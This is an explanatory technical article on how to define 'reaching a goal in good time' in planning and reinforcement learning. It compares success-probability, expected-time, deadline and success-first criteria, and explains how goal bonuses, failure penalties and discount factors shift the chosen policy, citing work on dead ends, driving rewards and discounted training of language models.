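# Specifying goals with time limits: success probability, expected completion time and the limits of reward design

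## What does it mean to reach a goal in good time?

Planning and reinforcement learning are branches of artificial intelligence that deal with agents acting step by step. In planning, the agent works from a model of its surroundings, while in reinforcement learning it learns from rewards by trial and error. Many tasks in both fields have a goal, such as a delivery address or a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The people who set these tasks usually want the agent to reach the goal and to do so soon, though most care more about reaching it than about speed. To turn that wish into something a computer can optimise, a designer must first decide what "in good time" means. The phrase has at least five readings, which can favour different plans.

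### A commuter's choices

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Those probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached its current state.

*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) illustrates the model with an employee travelling from home to work. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but one day in ten the trip takes 71 because of heavy traffic. Going by train takes 37 minutes nine times out of ten. When the train is late, the employee can wait three more minutes, again with a nine-in-ten chance that it comes, or go home and take the car or the bicycle.

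A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Always drive" is a policy, and so is "wait through three delays, then go home and cycle", although the state must then include the number of delays so far, because the next action depends on it. Reward is a number that the designer attaches to each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. If the reward is −1 for each minute, the return is minus the journey time in minutes. If it is instead 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, the average return equals the probability of arriving.

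The best policy depends on the employee's goal. The car has the lowest average time. Someone who wants a 95% chance of arriving within 40 minutes should take the train and wait if necessary, which works on 99% of days. Cycling always takes longer than 40 minutes, and driving does so too often. For a meeting that starts in exactly an hour, neither the car nor the train guarantees arrival on time, since the train could in principle keep running late. Cycling does, but Randour and colleagues give a better policy, which is to wait through three delays and then cycle. This never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37.

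### Success probability and time to goal

The commuter can always get to work, but many agents can fail permanently, and the model needs a few more terms to cover them.

The goal set contains the states that count as success; once the agent enters one, it stays there at no further cost. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state from which even the best policy has zero probability of reaching the goal. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes dead ends for one particular policy from dead ends for all policies. A robot whose policy sends it round in circles is in a dead end for that policy, but a different policy might free it. If the robot is at the bottom of a stairwell with a broken wheel, it may be in a dead end for all policies.

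Write T for the time to goal: the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal, or infinity if it never does. Two quantities then describe how a policy performs. The success probability, p, is the chance that T is finite:

p = P(T = 1) + P(T = 2) + P(T = 3) + …

The conditional time to goal, L, is the average of T over successful runs only:

L = (1 × P(T = 1) + 2 × P(T = 2) + 3 × P(T = 3) + …) / p

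L is undefined when p is zero. For other cases, Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) proved in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* that if a problem has finitely many states and the policy depends only on the current state, the success probability and the average cost of successful runs are both finite, wherever the dead ends lie. The plain average of T can be infinite in such problems.

### Five aims

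With these terms a designer who wants the goal "in good time" could mean any of the following.

1. Highest success probability: maximise p.
2. Least expected time: minimise E[T], the average of T over all runs, failures included.
3. On-time arrival: for a deadline H, maximise P(T ≤ H), the chance of success by step H.
4. Success first: maximise p and, among the policies that tie for the highest p, minimise L.
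5. Success floor: minimise L among the policies whose p is at least some required value, p_min.

Each criterion has its own literature. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, study the highest success probability, under which reaching the goal in ten steps counts the same as reaching it in ten thousand. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures* (2014) discusses on-time arrival as the Stochastic On Time Arrival problem, which covers both routes a traveller chooses before leaving and routes revised on the way. Kolobov and colleagues and Teichteil-Königsbuch both proposed the success-first criterion in 2012.

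Recent work on language models has adopted the success-first aim. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) treat every token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's written reasoning as a step, and a correct final answer as the goal. They call a policy a "shortest path policy" if it has the highest p and, among policies with that p, the lowest L, counting only successes within a fixed horizon. They care about L because long chains of reasoning use more computing power and keep users waiting.

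The list omits minimising L on its own because L doesn't measure how often a policy succeeds. A policy that succeeds once in a thousand runs, but takes only two steps when it does, has L = 2 and would beat every slower policy, however reliable. Minimising conditional time is sensible only when something else keeps the success probability high.

### Two routes

Suppose an agent has to choose between two routes. The direct route takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the agent is in a dead end at step 5. The long route takes 20 steps and always succeeds.

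| Aim | Direct route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success probability | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | Long |
| Least expected time | E[T] infinite | E[T] = 20 | Long |
| On-time arrival, H = 10 | 0.9 | 0 | Direct |
| On-time arrival, H = 20 | 0.9 | 1 | Long |
| Success first | p = 0.9, L = 5 | p = 1, L = 20 | Long |
| Success floor, p_min = 0.9 | Allowed, L = 5 | Allowed, L = 20 | Direct |
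| Success floor, p_min = 0.95 | Not allowed | Allowed, L = 20 | Long |

(The last row leaves out policies that toss a coin between the routes.)

Which route is better depends on numbers that the phrase "in good time" does not specify. The direct route is better for any deadline from step 5 to step 19, but extending the deadline to step 20 reverses the choice. Raising the minimum acceptable success probability to just above 0.9 also reverses it.

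The long route is best under three of the aims here, but those aims differ once the options change. If there is also a third route that takes 30 steps and always succeeds, it is as good as the 20-step route for a designer who only maximises p, but the 20-step route is better under success first. If instead the long route's success probability falls from 1 to 0.99, it is still the better route under highest success probability and success first, but least expected time no longer distinguishes the two routes because both averages are now infinite.

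### Why one failure in a thousand makes the average infinite

The infinite entry in the table follows from what happens after a failure. A run that ends in a dead end never reaches the goal, so if the clock keeps running, its time to goal exceeds any number one cares to name. After n steps the failed runs alone have added at least (1 − p) × n to the average. For the direct route that is 0.1 × n: 10 steps after 100, 100 steps after 1,000, and so on without limit. In short:

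E[T] = p × L + (1 − p) × ∞

which is infinite whenever p is below 1. The size of the risk makes no difference. A route that fails once in a thousand runs has the same infinite expected time as one that nearly always fails, and a certain route of a million steps beats them both. Few designers would endorse either judgement if someone put it to them plainly.

One fix is to stop counting steps when the agent enters a dead end, but this favors policies that fail quickly. The direct route then averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 steps and beats the long route's 20, but a policy that enters a dead end on its first step averages 1 and beats them both.

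Teichteil-Königsbuch gives a small example of the same problem, with general costs in place of steps. Two policies reach the goal with probability 0.95 and have expected total costs of 1.1 and 2.1. A third succeeds with probability only 0.05, but its expected cost is −0.9 because it usually incurs a cost of −1 on its way to the dead end. Minimising expected cost therefore selects the policy that fails 95% of the time. If each step spent in the dead end instead has a cost of 1, all the policies have infinite expected cost, so the criterion can't distinguish between them. Maximising p first, then minimising the average cost over successful runs alone, gives the same sensible answer in both versions.

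### The stochastic shortest path problem

The classical theory assumes the difficulty away. In a stochastic shortest path problem, actions have uncertain results and the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. If each step costs 1, this means reaching the goal in the least expected time. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, trace the problem to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time and called it a problem of pursuit. Others later called it the first passage problem and transient programming, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added the name stochastic shortest path.

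Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's main assumption has two parts. First, at least one policy is proper, which means that it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every starting state. Second, every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one starting state. When every step has a positive cost, the second part follows from the arithmetic in the last section. It matters when waiting has no cost, because an agent may then do best by never setting out. For this reason, they note, their theory doesn't cover optimal stopping problems, where no cost arises until the agent decides to stop.

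In return for the assumption, the designer gets a clean method. Let J(s) be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

J(s) = the minimum over actions a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

Here c(s, a) is the cost of the next step, and the sum is the average remaining cost over the states s′ where that step may lead. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that, under their assumptions, this equation has exactly one solution with zero cost at the goal, and that some proper policy attains it. They also proved that, under the same assumptions, a planner can find this solution by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side.

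This method fails at a dead end. With a cost of 1 per step, the equation there becomes J = 1 + J, which no finite number satisfies, and each round of the calculation adds 1 to the estimate. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, later relaxed the theory to allow cycles of steps whose total cost is zero or negative. They still required at least one proper policy, but even with one, the repeated calculation may not converge and an improper policy may be optimal.

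The classical assumption is that some policy reaches the goal with certainty. When it holds, L and E[T] are equal for every such policy, and least expected time and success first recommend the same thing. The two criteria can disagree only when no policy is certain to reach the goal.

The two-route example falls just outside the classical theory, because no policy reaches the goal from the dead end. Kolobov and colleagues show that the least-cost aim still makes sense when the agent has a known starting point and at least one policy that is certain to reach the goal from there, such as taking the long route. The problem is more serious when every policy risks reaching a dead end, as is common. Kolobov and colleagues mention rovers on Mars and robots in buildings with staircases. They also tested their methods on 21 problems from two domains of the international planning competitions, and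 most of the problems in both domains had dead ends that no policy could be sure of avoiding. A language model answering a hard question is in a similar position, because it cannot recover once it has committed to a wrong final answer, and no policy available to it answers every question correctly.

A route that is certain to succeed in the model may also be risky in the world. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, describe a drone whose planned path reaches its target under ideal conditions but passes so close to trees that wind could push it into one. They prefer to count how many such disturbances it takes to make a plan fail, because averages over a probabilistic model can hide how fragile an individual decision is. So p = 1 is often a claim about the model, and the aim of least expected time depends very heavily on that claim.

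When no policy is safe, the designer has to decide how bad failure is. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, a music fan remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, at great expense; an ordinary flight with a connection is far cheaper but might not. Missing the concert costs no more than the price of the ticket, so the fan should take the ordinary flight. Climbers planning an ascent of Everest cannot remove the risk either, but they may regard their own deaths as infinitely bad, and for them Kolobov and colleagues recommend the success-first ordering. A designer in the fan's position needs a penalty for failure, and usually sets it by hand, along with the penalty for each step and the reward for success.

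## Why do step costs, goal bonuses and failure penalties need retuning for each task?

The usual recipe charges the agent 1 for each step and pays it a goal bonus, R, on arrival. In the two-route example, an agent on the direct route takes 5 steps and collects the bonus nine times out of ten, so its average return is 0.9R − 5. On the long route it always collects the bonus, after 20 steps, and the return is R − 20. The long route scores higher when

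R − 20 > 0.9R − 5

which means R > 150. A designer who cares more about success than speed might choose R = 100, which looks generous beside journeys of 5 and 20 steps. The direct route would then return 85 on average and the long route 80, so the trained agent would fail one time in ten.

With no bonus, a policy that enters a dead end on its first step beats both routes. The direct route beats it only when the bonus R exceeds about 4.4.

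A failure penalty, D, leads to the same numbers. If the designer drops the bonus and charges D for ending in a dead end, the direct route returns −5 − 0.1D and the long route −20, so the long route wins when D > 150. The match is no accident. Paying R for success has the same effect on the ranking as giving every run R at the start and taking it back from the runs that fail. If a policy has success probability p and takes t steps on average before the run stops, its return with both payments is

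p × (R + D) − D − t

and only the sum R + D affects which policy comes out ahead. A bonus of 100 with a penalty of 60 is enough to select the long route.

This assumes that step costs stop at the dead end. In many training set-ups they continue until a time limit ends the run, which acts as a hidden failure penalty. With a limit of 100 steps, a failed run on the direct route incurs the cost of 95 more steps, so any bonus above 55 makes the long route score higher on average. If an engineer halves the limit to save computing time, the bonus must exceed 105 to have the same effect.

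The threshold also changes with the task. The table varies the long route and keeps the direct route unchanged. Step costs again stop at failure, and any failure on the long route happens at its last step.

| Long route | Extra steps | Gain in success probability | R must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, p = 1 | 15 | 0.1 | 150 |
| 200 steps, p = 1 | 195 | 0.1 | 1,950 |
| 20 steps, p = 0.91 | 15 | 0.01 | 1,500 |
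| 200 steps, p = 0.91 | 195 | 0.01 | 19,500 |

A bonus of 1,000 is more than enough for the first row but too small for the other three, even though the designer wants the same thing in all four.

### A bonus that is always large enough

Each threshold in the table is the extra time divided by the gain in success probability. If the agent chooses among a finite set of policies, the designer can therefore put success ahead of time in every comparison by setting

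R > (greatest difference in expected time) / (smallest gap in success probability)

Expected time is the average number of steps that incur the step cost, and the gap is the smallest one above zero. The rule can give a larger value than necessary. If the example also has a 30-step route that always succeeds, the rule gives 25 / 0.1 = 250, although 150 is still enough to make the 20-step route the best of the three.

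Even a bonus of this size does not always rank equally successful policies by their conditional time to goal, as success first requires. Suppose policies A and B both succeed with probability 0.9. A takes 20 steps when it succeeds and fails at step 1 when it doesn't. B takes 19 steps whether it succeeds or fails. B has the lower conditional time to goal, so it is better under success first. But A averages 18.1 steps over all runs, against 19 for B, because its failures end early, so A gets the higher return whatever the bonus. This discrepancy does not arise when the tied policies are certain to succeed.

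The designer seldom knows either number in the rule. A problem with 100 states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰⁰ policies that pick one fixed action per state, which is more than 10⁶⁰, and the smallest gap in success probability among them can be tiny. In reinforcement learning, there may be no model from which to calculate that gap. Distinguishing a success probability of 0.90 from 0.91 by experiment takes roughly 7,000 runs of each policy, and the designer would already need to have both policies, which the training is meant to find.

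Setting R to a million would make returns very noisy for an agent that learns from sampled runs. If a policy succeeds nine times in ten, its return varies by a million depending on whether the run succeeds, while saving a step changes it by 1. The agent would need an enormous number of runs to detect that one reliable route is slightly shorter than another, so in practice the designer would lose most of the incentive for speed.

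### Paying to give up

Planners that work from an exact model do not have the noise problem. Kolobov and colleagues worked out how a finite failure penalty should behave for these planners. The obvious version adds a cost of D when the agent enters a dead end and then stops the run. They found that this can make a state with some chance of success count as worse than a dead end. For example, if D = 100 and a state's only action costs 10.1 and leads to the goal with probability 0.1 and to a dead end otherwise, the state's expected cost is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, compared with 100 for the dead end. Kolobov and colleagues show that one can build the same kind of example for any larger D.

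Their remedy is to let the agent pay D and give up in any state. No state can then cost more than D, and the Bellman equation becomes

J(s) = min{D, the minimum over actions a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]}

Formally, giving up is an extra action, available in every state, that adds a penalty of D and ends the task. At a dead end, the repeated calculation now stops at D instead of adding 1 forever. The planner also doesn't need a list of dead ends in advance, which is useful because a problem description usually includes the goals but not the dead ends. In the two-route example, the agent gives up at the start if D is below about 5.6, takes the direct route if D is between about 5.6 and 150, and takes the long route if D is above 150.

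*Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs with Dead Ends*, a workshop version of the paper by Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, states a theorem that every problem has some threshold for the penalty D above which the finite-penalty model and the success-first ordering select the same policies. It only sketches the proof, which concerns success probability. Policies A and B above are a counterexample to the rest of the theorem: both have the highest available p, but the penalty selects the one with longer successful runs. Below the threshold, the finite-penalty model may not prefer the policy more likely to succeed. In one of the paper's examples, an action costing 1 leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability, and another costing 3 always reaches the goal. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner may return either a policy that always succeeds or one that fails half the time.

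Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty D, but they think a person can typically guess a good value by looking at the problem. Their experiments partly support this. They picked D = 500 after inspecting their 21 benchmark problems, and it gave a success-first policy on every one, at least ten times faster than solving for success first directly. However, they knew 500 was large enough because they had also solved every problem by the slower direct method. Raising D to 500 million lengthened the solution time by a factor of 1.5 at most, because their planner's heuristics recognised most dead ends immediately. When they switched the heuristics off, solution times rose by orders of magnitude, since the planner had to count up to D inside each dead end. A very large penalty is therefore workable for a planner with a good model and a good dead-end detector.

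### No value works for every problem

Freire and Delgado (2017) proved four theorems in *GUBS* about how widely a single value can be used across tasks, two for penalties and two for discount factors.

Their Theorem 2 covers a single problem. If one policy has a higher success probability than another, or if both always succeed and one has a lower cost, then the better policy also has the lower expected cost whenever the penalty exceeds some D₀. Their proof uses any D₀ greater than the better policy's cost divided by the gap in success probability. For the two routes that is 20 / 0.1 = 200, which is above the true threshold of 150 because the proof leaves out the direct route's cost.

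Theorem 3 shows that for any fixed failure penalty D, there is a problem in which the policy with the lower success probability has the lower expected cost. Suppose D = 1,000, each step costs 1, and one route always succeeds but takes 1,001 steps. The agent would rather give up and incur the penalty than take this route. If a second route takes 99 steps and succeeds 10% of the time, its expected cost is 99 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 999. The agent therefore chooses the second route, which fails 90% of the time, over the one that always succeeds.

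Theorems 4 and 5 prove the same two results for the discount factor, γ, which shrinks rewards and costs for each step of delay. Discounting gives an endless stay in a dead end a finite cost, so it acts as an implicit failure penalty. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 per step forever totals only 100. For any one problem, some γ close enough to 1 favours the policy that succeeds more often, provided the designer adds a goal reward, whose size in the proof again depends on the problem. But any fixed γ favours the less successful policy in some other problem. For example, an action might cost 1 and succeed with probability 0.9, with a cost of 1 for each step after a failure. At γ = 0.99 its expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9, so the agent prefers it to any action that is certain to succeed but costs more than 10.9.

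The constructions are artificial, but Freire and Delgado also tested a wide range of penalties and discount factors in an experiment. An agent has to cross a river that flows towards a waterfall. It can swim, or walk to a bridge and cross safely in 201 steps. They tried penalties from 1 to 10,000 and discount factors up to 0.999999999. Under the two weaker currents, none of these settings led the agent to choose the bridge, because it could walk some way upstream and then swim across with a success probability very near 1. The remaining chance of failure was so small that even a penalty of 10,000 did not justify the walk to the bridge.

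### What published driving rewards implied

The theorems would matter little in practice if designers chose these numbers with the trade-off in mind. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines whether they do. Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten closely, asking their authors for details missing from the papers. Nine of the ten reward functions could be used to compare three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one where the car stays parked.

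Under seven of the nine rewards, a crash scores higher than leaving the car parked, though almost anyone would prefer the car parked. For example, the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre trip, Knox and colleagues put the crash at 501 points and the parked car at 0. Rewarding progress in this way is a form of reward shaping, and here the points for progress far outweigh the penalty for the crash.

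For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk of crashing would make driving and staying parked equally good. They looked for the success probability p that satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return of each drive. One of the two, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing road junctions, consists of exactly the three numbers in this section: −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, +1 for getting across and −10 for a collision. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1. Staying put until the 20-second limit returns −1. The equation gives p = 0.835, so driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. Each crossing is only about 20 metres long, which works out at one collision every 110 metres.

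The same reward also determines how much saved time offsets a collision. The bonus and penalty add up to 11, which equals 1,100 steps at 0.01 each, or 220 seconds. A change in driving style that adds one collision per thousand crossings therefore raises the return if it saves more than 0.22 seconds per crossing. Probably nobody involved would have agreed to that tradeoff if they had seen it written out.

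Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashes about once per kilometre scores the same as a parked one. Knox and colleagues compared this rate with a rough estimate for legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, and found that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still score higher than a parked one.

To calculate these figures, Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and trip lengths for several papers. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and all nine were used in research rather than in cars on public roads. But the margins are so wide that the rewards would look hardly any better under more accurate assumptions.

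One practical argument for lenient penalties is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, and if crashes are heavily penalised, it may correctly learn that it should not drive, and then never improve. This can happen even with the junction reward, where an agent that crashes on half its crossings averages −4.65, well below the −1 for staying parked. Knox and colleagues accept this danger but reply that the description of the task should not depend on how well the agent currently drives, as the right penalty for a beginner does. They suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small collision penalty that is raised to its true value as the agent improves.

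In correspondence, eight of the research teams described how they designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. A reward tuned this way fits the algorithm, roads and length of training that the team used, and nobody knows what behavior it will produce under other conditions. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on reward design in autonomous driving, and noted that a good driving reward depends on region, weather and type of road.

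### When a finite price is the right one

A finite penalty can still be reasonable. The music fan who could hire a jet to reach a concert is right to risk missing it instead, and Freire and Delgado argue that a small increase in risk is acceptable if it saves a large cost. In their river example, the walker can cross by a bridge 10,000 metres away or swim from somewhere nearer, and the risk of being swept over the waterfall shrinks with every metre walked. If success comes first, the walker must go all the way to the bridge, however little the last few thousand metres add to safety. Governments put finite prices even on deaths. Knox and colleagues point out that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, and they suggest expressing every outcome of a drive in money so that the designer has no arbitrary weights to tune.

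Someone with a fixed exchange rate between steps and success does not need to retune the rewards whenever a route gets longer. Suppose a courier firm would accept 500 extra steps to turn one failed delivery into a success, and sets R + D = 500. A gain of 0.1 in success probability is then worth 50 steps. The agent takes the 20-step route, which adds 15 steps, and refuses the 200-step route, which adds 195. For this firm the refusal is correct. A designer who responds to the same refusal by raising R does not hold that exchange rate. They probably want something closer to putting success first, which no fixed rate can express across all tasks.

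R and D may need retuning even when they reflect the trade-off the designer wants between delay and failure. They set that trade-off in steps, so if an engineer shortens each step from 0.2 seconds to 0.1, the same R and D justify half as many seconds of delay. How much a failure matters can also depend on things the agent may be unable to observe. Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger going to a drug store, who may need urgent medicine or may only want a snack. Failing to arrive matters far more in the first case, but the car is unlikely to know which case it is in.

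## What does a discount factor trade away?

A designer can replace the step cost, the goal bonus and the failure penalty with a single number, the discount factor γ. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and each step it takes multiplies that reward by γ. A run that succeeds after T steps earns γ^T, and a failed run earns 0 however long it lasted. In the two-route example, the direct route returns 0.9 × γ⁵ on average and the long route returns γ²⁰.

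With γ = 0.99, these come to 0.856 for the risky direct route and 0.818 for the safe long route, so the agent takes the direct route. With γ = 0.995, they are 0.878 and 0.905, so the agent takes the long route. The order changes at γ ≈ 0.9930, where γ¹⁵ = 0.9.

### A constant risk of interruption

Discounting can be read as a chance of 1 − γ, after every step, that some outside event ends the task. The chance of lasting T steps is then γ^T, and the average return is the probability of reaching the goal before the task is cut off. At γ = 0.99, the task lasts 100 steps on average. Interruptions end the 20-step route early about 18% of the time, while interruptions and dead ends together stop the direct route only 14% of the time.

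If a robot's radio link fails on 1% of steps, this calculation is correct and the designer loses nothing by discounting. Usually there is no such risk, and the designer chose a γ below 1 to make the agent hurry or to make the learning algorithm more stable. The agent then weighs the real risk of failure against a risk of interruption that doesn't exist.

The threshold moves with the task, as it did for the goal bonus. The table uses the same four long routes as before.

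| Long route | γ must exceed | Average steps before cut-off at that γ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, p = 1 | 0.9930 | 143 |
| 200 steps, p = 1 | 0.99946 | 1,850 |
| 20 steps, p = 0.91 | 0.99926 | 1,360 |
| 200 steps, p = 0.91 | 0.999943 | 17,600 |

Halving the length of each step also raises the threshold. The two routes then take 10 and 40 steps, and γ must exceed 0.9965 instead of 0.9930.

Discounting values improvements in success probability differently from a step cost. At the 0.9930 threshold, 15 extra steps are worth taking to raise the success probability either from 0.9 to 1 or from 0.09 to 0.1, because only the ratio matters. With a goal bonus and a step cost, the improvement from 0.09 to 0.1 needs a bonus ten times as large to justify the same 15 steps. A designer who values every percentage point of success equally would therefore find a discounted agent too willing to spend time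 when success is unlikely.

A discounted agent may also choose the slower of two equally reliable policies. Suppose one policy always takes 20 steps, and another takes either 1 step or 41, with equal probability. The second averages 21 steps, but at γ = 0.99 its expected return is 0.826, compared with 0.818 for the first. Because γ^T falls more slowly as T grows, the gain from finishing 19 steps earlier outweighs the loss from finishing 21 steps later. The first policy has the higher return only when γ is above about 0.995.

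### What happens as γ approaches 1

Both distortions shrink as γ gets closer to 1. Ayoub and colleagues made this precise for tasks with a longest allowed run of H steps and a yes-or-no reward at the end. They write the average discounted return of a policy as

J = p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)] + remainder

where p is the success probability, L is the conditional time to goal, and the remainder is never larger than ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)². The formula has L − 1 instead of L because they start discounting after the first step, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. It comes from the approximation that multiplying by γ a total of n times takes away about n × (1 − γ), averaged over the successful runs. For the long route at γ = 0.999 it gives 0.981, against an exact value of 0.98117.

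As γ approaches 1, the time penalty shrinks towards zero but a difference in p does not, so a policy with a lower success probability eventually scores below one with a higher probability. Among policies with the same p, the time penalty eventually determines the ranking because the remainder shrinks even faster, so the policy with the lowest L scores highest.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some value up to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that in tasks of this kind every Blackwell optimal policy maximises p and, among the policies that do so, minimises L. This is the success-first ordering, and the designer gets it from a plain completion reward with no failure penalty.

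They also prove that such a policy exists when the agent chooses from a finite set. With a fixed horizon, the difference between two policies' returns is a polynomial in γ, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots. Between the largest root below 1 for any pair of policies and 1 itself, the ranking of the policies doesn't change. For the two routes, the difference is γ¹⁹ − 0.9γ⁴, and its largest root below 1 is the 0.9930 found earlier.

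### How close is close enough?

The Blackwell discount factor is the lowest value above which the policies ranked best under discounting are always the Blackwell optimal ones. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) introduced it in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, partly because an optimal policy at one discount factor can mislead. In one of their examples, an action is optimal for γ up to 1/4, stops being optimal, and becomes optimal again from 1/2 onwards. At γ = 3/4, a different action that is not Blackwell optimal is also optimal, so a designer who solves the problem at that value could end up with either.

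The Blackwell discount factor depends on the lengths and risks of the routes, as the table above shows, and on which policies the agent can choose. If the agent in the original example gains a third option that takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 0.99, the threshold rises from 0.9930 to about 0.9990, even though the original two routes stay the same.

Ayoub and colleagues derive a value of γ that is guaranteed to be high enough, given the number of states, the rewards and the precision of the probabilities, but it is too close to 1 to be of practical use. For a problem with ten states (counting the time step as part of the state), where every probability is a multiple of 0.1 and the only reward is 1, the formula gives a γ within about 10⁻⁵⁵³ of 1, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to 1. The true threshold for a problem that size may well be 0.99.

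They point out that a single γ can serve any finite collection of problems, because the designer can take the highest of the individual thresholds. This is compatible with Freire and Delgado's theorem that every fixed γ picks the less successful policy in some problem, because a γ that works for all the known problems may still fail on a new one.

With infinitely many policies, there may be no threshold. For example, a robot that can drive at any speed might save time in proportion to how far it exceeds the safest speed, while the added risk of a crash grows with the square of that excess. At any γ below 1, the time saved by a small enough excess outweighs the added risk, so the discounted optimum is always a little less safe than it could be. Language models have this problem during training, because their next-token probabilities can be adjusted continuously. Ayoub and colleagues avoid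 it by analysing the deployed model, which always picks the most probable token and so belongs to a finite set. But their theorem doesn't guarantee that training, which adjusts the probabilities, produces the best model in that set.

The calculation is easier for a designer who can tolerate a small loss in success probability. Let p* be the highest available success probability and L* the time that the best policy takes when it succeeds. That policy's discounted return is at least p* × [1 − (1 − γ)(L* − 1)]. The optimal policy under discounting returns at least as much, and no policy's return exceeds its success probability. The loss in success probability is therefore at most p* × (1 − γ)(L* − 1). With γ = 0.9995 and a best route of 20 steps, discounting lowers the success probability by no more than one percentage point, whatever other policies are available. The designer still needs to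 know roughly how long the task takes, but not the tiny gaps in success probability between policies.

### Is a small step cost the same thing?

Ayoub and colleagues state that a small negative reward per step is equivalent to discounting in this setting, and suggest that their results extend to such penalties. The claim nearly holds for the two routes. With a completion reward of 1, the long route has the higher expected return when the step penalty is below 1/150, or 0.0067, which is close to the discounting threshold of 1 − γ below 0.0070. A small enough step penalty also ranks any finite set of policies by success probability first, as a large enough goal bonus does.

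The two part ways when policies tie. A step cost c gives a return of

p − c × [p × L + (1 − p) × F]

where F is the average length of failed runs. Discounting contains no F, because a failed run earns 0 whether it lasted one step or a thousand. With policies A and B from the discussion of large bonuses, any step cost ranks A higher because its failures are quick, whereas any discount ranks B higher because its successes are quicker, as success first requires. The equivalence therefore fails whenever the best available policies sometimes fail and their failures differ in length.

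The difference between a per-token penalty and a discount factor matters for hard questions. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a language model can either reason for 4,000 tokens with a 5% chance of being correct or reply at once and be wrong. With a penalty of 0.00002 per token, reasoning returns 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03 and replying at once returns about 0, so the model does better by giving up. With a discount factor of 0.99998 per token, reasoning is worth 0.046, so the model does better by trying. An operator with a large electricity bill might still prefer the model that gives up.

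A step cost and a discounted completion reward rank policies identically in one unusual case, where the designer discounts the step cost and keeps applying it forever after a failure. A run that succeeds after T steps then has a total cost of (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ), and a failed run has a total cost of 1 / (1 − γ).

### Discounted training of language models

To test the theory, Ayoub and colleagues trained four open-weight language models on mathematics problems, with and without a discount. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ for every token of reasoning, but did not discount the final answer or a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school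 problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The models sometimes left out tags that the answer checker needed, or dropped zeros from long integers.

They also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, because a model trained to be brief can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Where necessary, they sampled more answers so that the models trained with a discount factor did not learn from less text because their answers were shorter.

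The results for the two smaller models are averages over three training runs, with ten evaluations of each. The problems in MATH are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Model and test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Mean tokens, no discount | Mean tokens, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 217.6 | 170.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125.4 | 108.7 |
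| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491.3 | 385.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328.4 | 257.7 |

Answers became 13% to 22% shorter, and accuracy hardly changed. The token counts include both correct and incorrect answers, so they are not exactly the L in the theorem.

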